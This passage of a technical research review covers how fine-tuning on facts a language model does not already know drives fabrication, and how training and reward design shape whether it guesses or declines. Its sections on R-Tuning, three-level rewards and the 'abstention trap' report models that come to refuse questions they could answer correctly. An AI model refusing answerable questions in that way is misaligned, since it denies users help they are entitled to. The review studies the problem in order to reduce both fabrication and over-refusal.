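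These gaps appeared even though the team tuned early stopping separately for each set. They are consistent with the finding that Unknown facts are neutral at that point, because that finding concerns adding unknown facts to the known ones rather than replacing known facts with them. Replacement lowers accuracy at early stopping in both studies because the model loses useful examples. Adding unknown facts made almost no difference for PaLM. For Ghosal and colleagues, using the whole training set was no better than using a well-chosen, better-known part of it. On the history questions, Llama-7B scored 58.8% with the whole set and 61.4% with the better-known half.

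### The same questions with different answers

Questions about obscure facts may simply be harder. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, held the questions fixed and changed the answers. They used multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law, with three Llama 2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. For each model they built three training sets of equal size:

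- questions that the base model got right, with the correct answers
- questions that it got wrong, with the correct answers
- the same questions that it got wrong, with the wrong answers that the model itself had given

As expected, the first set beat the second, by 11 to 15 points on average depending on the test. More surprisingly, the third set also beat the second, by 5 to 10 points on average. Training on only wrong answers to the domain questions gave better results than training on correct ones in 45 of 48 comparisons.

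Both sets contained the same questions, so the difference must come from the answers, not from how hard or obscure the questions were. The model's own wrong answers were already the ones it was most likely to give, so training on them presumably changed the weights less.

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues kept the correct answers but added the information needed to answer each question to its training prompt, so the model could take the answer from the prompt instead of memorising it. Average accuracy across three models rose from 35.6% to 42.8%. This is good evidence that the harm comes from training a model to produce facts it hadn't already learned, although the longer prompts may also have changed what the model learned.

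But complete agreement with the base model wasn't always best. When the team mixed correct answers with the model's own wrong ones, some mixture usually did better than either extreme. Accuracy was higher when the fine-tuned model ranked the options similarly to the base model, but this is only a correlation, and it wasn't statistically significant for the smallest Llama model. Multiple-choice tests also reward guessing and offer no way to decline, so they measure fabrication even less directly than short answers do.

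### Other models and the timing of the harm

The basic result holds for other models. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that LLaMA-7B did best after training on 2,500 known facts, worse after training on a mixture, and worst after training on 2,500 unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the PaLM design on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and found that accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 15 points when training included Unknown facts but stayed stable otherwise.

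Dang and colleagues also used real questions from EntityQuestions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on four relations and replaced the facts for one of them with Unknown ones. The model lost about 37% of its accuracy on that relation, 3% on the other three and 7% on a broader test. Larger models also lost accuracy. In the experiment with invented people, Qwen2.5-32B lost 74% of its accuracy on the affected attribute after one epoch.

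Fine-tuning on unknown facts may also harm more than factual recall. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reports that models learned the most new facts from a mixture of Unknown and HighlyKnown ones, but then scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Training on even a few unknown facts among many familiar ones could substantially lower MMLU scores.

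These studies differ on when the harm appears. In PaLM it appeared late, as the model learned the Unknown facts. In Dang and colleagues' experiment with invented people, the small Qwen model had lost 52% of its accuracy on the affected attribute after one epoch, 53% after five and 49% after 20. It could answer only about half of the unknown training questions after three epochs and more than 95% after 20, so learning more of them didn't make the harm worse. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) likewise reports that fine-tuning on new invented people quickly damaged what a model knew about earlier ones, well before it had learned the new facts. Mixing the old facts back into the training data helped only partly.

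The disagreement may come partly from the choice of baseline. Dang and colleagues compare against a model trained on *known* facts about the same attribute, so an early drop in accuracy could reflect both harm from the unknown facts and the lack of practice on known ones. Training another model with no questions about that attribute would separate the two effects, much as deleting the Unknown questions did for PaLM.

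Training on some known facts seems to protect a model's accuracy. When Dang and colleagues gradually replaced the known facts about one attribute with unknown ones, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply once unknown facts dominated, the same pattern that the regression did not capture in PaLM. When they removed all the known facts about the attribute and left only a few unknown ones, accuracy fell sharply, even though those few made up a tiny part of the training data.

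## Does the effect hold in long answers and ordinary instruction data?

Most of these experiments trained models on answers a few words long, each stating a single fact. Data for training assistants, such as the crowd-sourced conversations in Open Assistant, includes requests for explanations, jokes and computer code, and an answer may run to several paragraphs. Becker and colleagues split 3,467 Open Assistant answers into single claims and found 18.5 per answer on average. About 11 or 12 of those required factual knowledge, and by their test two or three of these were unknown to Qwen 3 4B.

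Researchers therefore can't classify a typical answer as known or unknown as a whole, and have to extract and test each claim. Extraction introduces errors. A program may pull out "He has appeared in numerous films", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. Extraction also misses knowledge that an answer requires but never states, such as the structure of a haiku when the request is to write one. Removing claims from an answer also makes it shorter and less detailed, so a model trained on edited answers may fabricate less simply because it has learned to say less.

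There are signs that ordinary instruction data does harm. For example, when Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned on the Alpaca data, accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, looked for the effect in biographies. They had Llama 2 7B write about 500 people, with and without retrieved documents. They then fine-tuned the model separately on each set of answers and tested it without documents on 183 people. The retrieved documents made the answers more accurate, raising the FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. But the model trained on these answers scored 35.7, while the one trained on the answers written without documents scored 37.9.

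That gap is small for 183 biographies. A larger one appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable than the other. When the team used the document-based biographies as the preferred answers and the model's own as the others, the score fell to 23.5, with about 35 false claims per biography. When both answers came from the model and the more accurate one was preferred, the score rose to 41.6. But nobody had tested which claims the model knew. DPO also reinforces any difference between the two kinds of answer, so the model may have learned to include more detail, whether or not the details in training were unfamiliar.

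### Three ways to edit the training answers

FLAME, the method that Lin and colleagues built on this result, replaces human answers with the base model's own when a prompt calls for facts. A language model first identifies these prompts. For each one, the base model is given up to five similar prompts with human answers and generates ten answers, which become the training data. Other prompts, such as requests for a story, keep their human answers.

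With Llama 2 70B and 3,200 Open Assistant prompts, this raised the biography FActScore from 44.7 to 49.5. The average biography had 7.3 fewer false claims and 1.2 fewer true ones, and a judge model rated the two versions about equally good at following instructions. But the score didn't improve on one of two other sets of factual prompts.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, keep the human answers and cut the claims that the base model finds least probable. Their method, UNIT-cut, looks at the words the model might have written at each point in a claim:

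score for a word = (probability of alternatives with the same meaning) / (probability of alternatives that have the same meaning or contradict it)

The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of these scores. Suppose an answer says that Quillbrook is in Tamsin County, and the model gives Tamsin a probability of 20%, Washington 50% and Jefferson 30%. The score for "Tamsin" is 0.2, and if every other word scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.8. Grouping alternatives by meaning makes it less likely that a fact the model knows will get a low score because the model prefers another wording. The score still depends on the preceding text, so a claim can look familiar because an earlier sentence revealed it.

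UNIT-cut removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the data set, and another language model rewrites the remaining claims as fluent answers. The one-quarter cutoff is a convention, so the method removes as many claims for a model that knows nearly everything in the data as for one that knows half of it.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on different mixtures of human-written answers, and the edited data made the models more truthful in all 32 comparisons, by 1 to 21 points. With the full set of LFRQA, a collection of long answers on subjects such as medicine and finance, editing raised Llama's biography score from 50 to 71 and Qwen's from 50 to 54. A judge model instructed to ignore whether answers were true rated Llama's less informative in every comparison, but Qwen's more informative in 11 of 16, so in those 11 the better accuracy didn't come from saying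 less.

These models were trained for only three epochs. Removing the Unknown questions from PaLM's training data barely affected it at a similarly early stage, so the harm seems to come sooner in these models. But UNIT-cut also changes how much detail each answer contains, which removing whole questions does not. Deleting a random quarter of the claims would show how much of the gain comes from shorter answers alone.

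### Quizzing the base model on each claim

Recall Rewrite, the method from Becker and colleagues, tests knowledge more directly. GPT-5 mini splits each human answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions and simple reasoning. For each remaining claim it writes five questions, and the base model answers each question twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim counts as known if

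(questions with at least one supporting answer) ≥ 2 and (questions with at least one contradicting answer) ≤ 2

The rule requires two supporting questions in case one gives the answer away, and allows two contradicting ones because a vague question can have several valid answers.

One example is the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Qwen 3 4B gave at least one supporting answer to each, which easily meets the first condition. But for three questions it also gave an answer with the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków or Lublin). The limit is two such questions, so the method labelled the claim unknown and removed it, although nine of the ten answers gave the right year.

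| Claim | Answers that support / contradict / do neither | Questions with a supporting answer | Questions with a contradicting answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter is about 85% of the matter in the universe | 10 answers: 0 / 10 / 0 | 0 | 5 | Removed |
| Warsaw became the capital in 1596 | 10 answers: 7 / 3 / 0 | 5 | 3 | Removed |
| The capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 | 10 answers: 4 / 0 / 6 | At least 2 | 0 | Kept |
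| A large language model is trained to process and generate human language | 10 answers: 2 / 0 / 8 | 1 | 0 | Removed |

The method worked as intended on the dark matter claim. The claim is true, but the model answered 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The last claim failed because the model kept answering "a language model", without "large", and the judge didn't count that as support.

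About 5% of the removed claims were supported by at least six of the ten answers, and another 19% were not contradicted by any. The model's knowledge probably covered some of these claims. The method labelled 21% of the knowledge-dependent claims unknown for Qwen 3 4B and 19% for OLMo 3 7B, which gives a rough idea of the knowledge mismatch in ordinary instruction data.

Finally, GPT-5 mini rewrites each answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it substitutes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." It replaced 302 answers in Qwen's training set this way. Seven of these refusals make no sense as a response to missing knowledge, because they replaced answers from which no claim had been removed. One of those answers was a simple deduction about whether someone had eaten pizza.

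### Comparing the methods on one model

Becker and colleagues applied all three methods to the same Open Assistant data and trained Qwen 3 4B on each version. They also added a fourth method, Evidence Rewrite. Like FLAME, it starts from the base model's own answer, but it then has the model expand that answer, checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones. They tested the trained models on the 500 biographies and the 500 WildHalu entities.

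| Training answers | WildHalu prompts declined | WildHalu claims supported | Biographies declined | Number of supported claims in biographies | Biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, unedited | 2 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

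FLAME didn't improve on ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because of model size. Qwen 3 4B is far smaller than Llama 2 70B, so its own answers probably contain more falsehoods, and FLAME trains on those answers without checking them. Evidence Rewrite did better, which fits this explanation, but part of its gain came from the expansion step. Without that step, checking the claims raised the supported share in biographies from 34.0% to only 37.8%. The missing preference stage can't explain FLAME's result, because in the original study the fine-tuning stage alone had raised the score by nearly 5 points.

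This result seems to conflict with the multiple-choice experiments by Ren and colleagues, in which training on a model's own wrong answers did less harm than training on correct answers it didn't know. Long answers may differ because a model that writes freely can learn to add more invented detail, while a model answering multiple-choice questions can only pick another option.

UNIT-cut gives the clearest evidence that unfamiliar claims cause fabrication. Its model made about a third fewer false claims in biographies than the ordinary model, roughly 6,100 compared with 9,000. It almost never declined to answer and made as many supported claims, so neither refusals nor a loss of true content can explain the drop.

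Part of Recall Rewrite's larger gain comes from selection, because the model declined to write half the biographies. For nine in ten of the people it declined to write about, less than 40% of what the ordinary model wrote was true. For example, the ordinary model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show and come tenth at Eurovision. The Recall Rewrite model declined to write about her.

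Comparing the models only on the 248 people for whom both wrote biographies removes this selection effect. The ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography (49% true). The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56% true). Of the 20-point rise in the supported share, about 12 points came from declining to write the hardest biographies and 8 from more accurate writing. On WildHalu, the rise was 8 points, and about 5 remain after the same comparison.

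The number of refusals in the training data also matters a lot. When the data kept the same edited answers but included only 100 refusals instead of 302, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252. The supported share on biographies fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's, while on WildHalu it fell by only 1.4 points. Most of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies thus depended on the additional refusals.

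A stricter filter raised the supported share of biography claims from 43.9% to 49.8%. It required three questions with *two* supporting answers each, and training again included 100 refusals. The model declined 65 biographies, almost the same number as before, and made slightly more supported claims. There was no such gain on WildHalu.

### Changing only the share of known claims

These methods differ in many ways besides how many unknown claims they leave in. Becker and colleagues therefore built three training sets for Qwen 3 4B from the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and every answer kept the claims that need no factual knowledge. Of the claims that do need it, one set kept only known ones, another kept equal numbers of known and unknown ones, and the third kept only unknown ones.

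| Known share of knowledge-dependent claims | Claims per training answer | Biographies declined | Biography FActScore | FActScore without refusals | Biography claims supported | WildHalu claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 69.9 | 47 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 38.7 | 37 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 38.4 | 38 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

FActScore counts refusals as perfect answers. Without them, the gap between the first two sets shrinks from 31 points to about 10. Selection probably accounts for part of the remaining gap too. If selection mattered as much as it did in the main comparison, about 5 of the 12 points in the supported share would remain. On WildHalu, where fewer refusals leave less room for selection, the gap was about 6 points.

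The number of claims per training answer also varied, because there were fewer unknown claims than known ones to keep, but this is unlikely to explain the result. If shorter training answers made a model more accurate by teaching it to say less, the model trained on no known claims should have done best. At test time, the model trained on 100% known claims wrote biographies with about 18 claims, and the model trained on 0% wrote biographies with about 19, but the 100% model was considerably more accurate.

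About one example in seven was a refusal in all three training sets. When the other answers contained only known claims, the model declined to write 43% of the biographies. When half or all of the knowledge-dependent claims were unknown, it declined fewer than 3%. The refusal examples had little effect when the answers beside them also required facts the model lacked. This follows from Gao and Schulman's argument, because the rule "decline when the fact is missing" no longer fits the training data. The model trained on known claims also declined questions about invented concepts more reliably than the other two.

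This tests their argument much more directly than a fall in accuracy on short questions does. But it covers only one model and one data set. As in the PaLM experiment, unknown claims may also differ from known ones in other ways. For example, if unknown claims more often concern exact dates or quantities, training on them may also teach a model to give such details.

The results for 50% and 0% known are nearly identical, though they should differ if each unknown claim adds to the harm. The harm may already be complete at 50%, or it may depend on whether refusals remain predictable from what the model knows. Three data points are too few to tell, and the unedited data, at about 80% known, falls in a range the experiment didn't test.

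Something besides the share of known claims must also affect accuracy. The model trained with no known claims did slightly better on biographies than the one trained on the unedited answers, with 39.1% of claims supported against 36.0%. Its training set was smaller and included refusals, and the answers were shorter and rewritten by GPT-5 mini. Any of these differences could have helped.

### What later training changes

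The developers of OLMo 3 published versions of their 7-billion-parameter model from each stage of its later training: fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Becker and colleagues tested all three versions and two models they had fine-tuned from the same base model.

| Model | Biographies declined | Number of supported claims in biographies | Biography claims supported | WildHalu claims supported |
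|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| OLMo 3 after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| Base model with unedited Open Assistant answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| Base model with Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

The biggest change came with DPO, which raised the number of biographies the model declined to write from 9 to 200. The model still made more supported claims in total because it wrote much more about the people it did cover. Part of the increase in accuracy must again come from which people the model chose to write about. On WildHalu, the official versions hardly differed, and Recall Rewrite did better than they did without any later training. Each official stage also used new data, so the comparison can't show whether the training method or the data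 caused the changes.

DPO doesn't always have this effect. When Lin and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 70B better at following instructions, false claims rose from about 27 to 35 per biography, because the preferred answers were longer and more detailed. When they added pairs chosen for accuracy, false claims rose only to about 30. DPO's effect on fabrication evidently depends on which answers the developers prefer.

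More fine-tuning data doesn't seem to be enough. Qwen 3 4B trained on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction set, declined to write one biography, and only 34% of its claims were supported. Alibaba's own fully trained version of the model declined 243, and 60.5% of its claims were supported. Alibaba hasn't published the training data, so it is unclear whether the company avoided the mismatch or corrected its effects later. None of these studies tested whether the gains from Recall Rewrite would last through full later training or add to the gains from it.

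## What decides whether a model guesses or declines when it does not know?

In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, Qwen 3 4B declined to answer far less often when its fine-tuning answers included many claims the model did not already know. Each version started from the same base model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, so fine-tuning must have changed how the model responded to those gaps.

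Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a rule for what the model learns. If it lacks the knowledge to answer a training question, it can still reduce its loss (the error that training minimises) by learning which answers usually go with such questions. They call this a "blind guess" and hypothesise that the model falls back on it when a user asks about something unfamiliar. In symbols, the blind guess is

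P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples, *L* is the loss and *sᵢ* is the target answer for example *i* (or, in reinforcement learning, its reward). *P* doesn't depend on the question. It is the one distribution over answers that does best on all the unfamiliar examples together.

In SFT, this distribution is how often each answer occurs. Suppose the unfamiliar examples are multiple-choice questions, and the target is B for half of them and C for the other half. A model that gives all four letters a probability of 25% has an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If it gives B and C 50% each, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, the lowest possible without using the question.

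Leo Gao argues that a model guesses a missing fact from its own prior beliefs. Under the hypothesis discussed here, the guess instead comes from the answers in the fine-tuning data, so developers can change it. If every unfamiliar example in that data had the answer "I don't know", that would become the model's best blind guess.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B with MMLU's four-option questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right answer a probability below about 70%. Half of the training examples were unfamiliar. In one training set, the target answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the familiar examples kept that even spread, but the targets of the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

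Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. A and D were each the target in 12.5% of the second training set, so a model that had learned only the overall frequencies would have kept giving each of them about that probability. The second model's fallback to B and C therefore seems to come specifically from the unfamiliar training examples.

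The next experiment used TriviaQA to test abstention. A question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. One training set had the right answer to every question, and a second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". A third had the same number of "I don't know" answers, but they were placed at random.

As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second said "I don't know" more often. The third model declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. Refusals in the training data therefore teach a model to decline selectively only if they are attached to questions it can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) report the same patterns for Mistral 7B in the conference version of the paper.

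The TriviaQA results don't show that wrong answers follow the distribution of answers in training, because the researchers only marked them as wrong. Taken literally, the hypothesis implies that a model might give a year as the answer to a question about a novelist, if years were common answers among the unfamiliar examples. A real model presumably uses the question to choose a plausible kind of answer, as in the shortcut Ghosal and colleagues described. Kang and colleagues note that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

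All the training sets in these experiments included unfamiliar examples. The experiments show that the answers attached to those examples shape how a model responds when it does not know, but they do not show what a model would do if it had never trained on such examples.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy on PaLM 2-S. They took the training set in which half the questions were Unknown and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model trained on this new set answered only 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is about 36% of all questions. The model trained on the original answers had an accuracy of 43.0%.

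| Training answers for Unknown questions | Stage | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 43.0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 61.8% |
| Correct answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% | 61.8% |

The model trained to abstain gave fewer right answers in total, so its higher accuracy on the questions it answered could be due entirely to which questions it declined. At early stopping, wrong answers fell by about 35 points and right answers by about 7. This is still useful, because the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

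The model trained on relabelled data also kept its accuracy on answered questions during longer training, while the other model got worse. But relabelling both adds refusals and removes the new facts from the training data. Deleting the Unknown questions protected accuracy similarly, so the refusals may not be what prevented the decline.

Training with "I don't know" labels can also make a model decline questions it could previously answer. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions using one such method, R-Tuning. Before this training, the model correctly answered 81.7% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Afterwards, it declined 87.8% of them. Perhaps the model had learned to treat an unfamiliar type of question like an unfamiliar fact.

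### Changing the reward for declining

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

Suppose a model earns 2 points for a correct answer and loses 3 for a wrong one. If declining earns 0, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 60%. If declining also loses 3 points, answering has the higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of being right. For example, a random guess among four options has an expected reward of −1.75, which is worse than 0 but better than −3.

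The researchers trained models under both schemes, changing only the reward for declining. On both MMLU and TriviaQA, as questions became less familiar, models that lost 3 points for declining guessed more often, while those that lost nothing declined more often. All the models had first gone through SFT that taught them to decline some of the time, so the reward had an existing behaviour to strengthen or weaken.

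*TruthRL* reports a similar comparison for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents. Before this training, the model answered 32.1% of the questions correctly, got 53.1% wrong and declined the rest. After training with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, it never declined, and wrong answers rose to 63.3%. When declining earned 0 instead of −1, wrong answers fell to 20.5% and right answers were at 31.0%, almost the same as before training.

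The difference comes from how the training algorithm, GRPO, uses rewards. The model writes several responses to the same question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If one response is wrong and another is "I don't know", the two-level reward scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from the pair. If another response is right, "I don't know" scores below average and becomes less likely. The two-level reward can therefore discourage abstention but never encourage it. A three-level reward can encourage it because "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer, though still lower than a right one.

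*TruthRL* also varied the reward for declining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If declining earns *r*, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. These results are for questions with retrieved documents, so they don't measure only the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
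|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off between accuracy and hallucination across several models and datasets.

The clearest comparison uses a subset of difficult questions that almost none of the trained models answered correctly, even with documents. The model trained with the two-level reward gave false answers to nearly all of them, while the model trained with the three-level reward gave false answers to 15.5% and declined the rest. Since neither model could answer these questions, the difference is in whether they guessed or declined when they didn't know.

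### When training goes too far

Rewarding a model for declining can also lead it to decline questions it could answer. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions under several schemes and tested it on new questions from the same set. The last column shows the hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong out of questions not answered correctly |
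|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 90% |
| SFT on correct answers | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 100% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 24% |
| Two-level reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 18% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 29% |

The two-level reward eliminated abstention, produced by far the most right answers, and reduced wrong answers as a share of all questions. The three-level reward reduced wrong answers the most but also lost some right ones. The loss of right answers was much larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which declined 83.0% of the questions and whose right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

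Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, when a group includes an "I don't know", the other answers are often all wrong, which makes the model more likely to decline. In some runs, the model soon declined every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so it had nothing left to learn from. The trap isn't inevitable, since *TruthRL* reports a much smaller loss for the same Qwen model after training on other questions. The collapse was worst with the smallest batches.

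KARL, the proposed alternative, penalises declining as heavily as a wrong answer if any response in the group for that question is right. If none is right, declining earns +1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the two-level reward instead, so that the model learns to produce more of what it knows before it learns when to decline.

KARL kept more right answers than the three-level reward but also gave more wrong ones. Which result is better depends on how harmful an error is. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, KARL scores 26.0 and the three-level reward scores 23.4. If each wrong answer cancels three, KARL scores −7.4 and the three-level reward scores 0.4. KARL's test for what a model can answer has the same weakness as SliCK's Known category, because one lucky guess is enough to make declining count as a mistake.

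When Gao and colleagues used only the two-level reward in the first stage, the model stopped declining to answer. It never started again, even though the second stage rewarded declining, because it no longer produced any "I don't know" responses for the algorithm to reinforce. Rewards can change how often a model declines only if it already declines sometimes.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse the collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5 and declining earns 0. A model should then answer only when it is more than 82% sure. But if it is right about 60% of the time, answering every question earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −1.2 points. Training therefore makes the model less likely to answer in general, including on questions it knows well.

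The reward available on those well-known questions might stop the slide, as might the penalty that developers usually add to keep a model close to its starting version. But the effect of both on the tendency to answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the probability of answering. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both effects weaken as the slide gets worse. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so training appears to be going well.

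GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers, because it divides by the spread of rewards in each group of responses. If seven of eight responses decline and one answers, the answer scores +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, instead of the 82% that a penalty of 4.5 was meant to require.

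Within ten training steps in one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. Che and colleagues' proofs cover simplified models in which the decision to answer is partly separate from the content of the answer, and they acknowledge that the proofs don't cover ordinary transformers. They suggest training a model always to answer and to report its confidence, then hiding low-confidence answers from users. In their tests, this improved accuracy and calibration, and users received answers to more questions.

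### Reward models have knowledge gaps too

Developers often can't check every claim in a long answer during training, so they use a reward model to estimate the answer's score. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers also depend on the unfamiliar examples it was trained on. If those examples all contained true answers, the reward model predicted high scores for unfamiliar answers, including false ones. If the examples all contained false answers, it predicted low scores.

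A reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims can train a language model to invent more of them. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues trained a "conservative" reward model on text written by Llama 2 7B, the model they built the reward model from. Llama's text on subjects outside its knowledge was mostly false and so received low scores, which trained the reward model to score unfamiliar claims cautiously. They compared it with a standard reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5, which had knowledge that Llama lacked.

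| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward model made many fewer false claims than the SFT model and at least as many true ones, so its accuracy didn't improve merely because it said less. For *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and its owner, Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described the show in one sentence as a series of short films featuring puppets, which was mostly right, but "short films" was wrong.

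### Features that respond to familiar names

To decline selectively, a model needs some internal signal of what it knows. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

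They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities and others on unknown ones, across all four types. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, one feature responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown entities were active more often, as expected.

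To switch a feature on, the researchers added its direction to the hidden state, at about twice the hidden state's usual size. They also edited the weights so that the model could no longer write in the unknown-entity direction. In the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, they tested the effects on 100 questions about unknown entities:

- Switching on the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every time.
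- Removing that direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals.
- Switching on the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model had declined a question about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, but now made up an answer.

Switching on the unknown-entity feature could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. This may be partly because the feature interferes with recall. When Ferrando and colleagues switched it on, parts of the network that retrieve facts attended less to the entity's name. The effects on refusal were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

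Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Apparently, pretraining had already produced a signal for whether a subject is familiar, and fine-tuning connected that signal to declining to answer. This would explain how a few thousand examples can teach a model to abstain on new subjects.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model did not know which sport Michael Batkin plays. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it in a chat which sport Batkin plays, with the same weights, it said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

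In a chat, "can't answer" features seem to be active by default. Features for known people and known answers suppress them, so a question about Michael Jordan gets the answer "Basketball". Nothing suppresses them for Batkin, so the model declines. The researchers tested this by changing features in the original model. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, and sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

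Strengthening the unknown-name features, however, didn't make Claude decline the Jordan question, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose these examples from the prompts, about a quarter of the total, for which their method gave a satisfying explanation.

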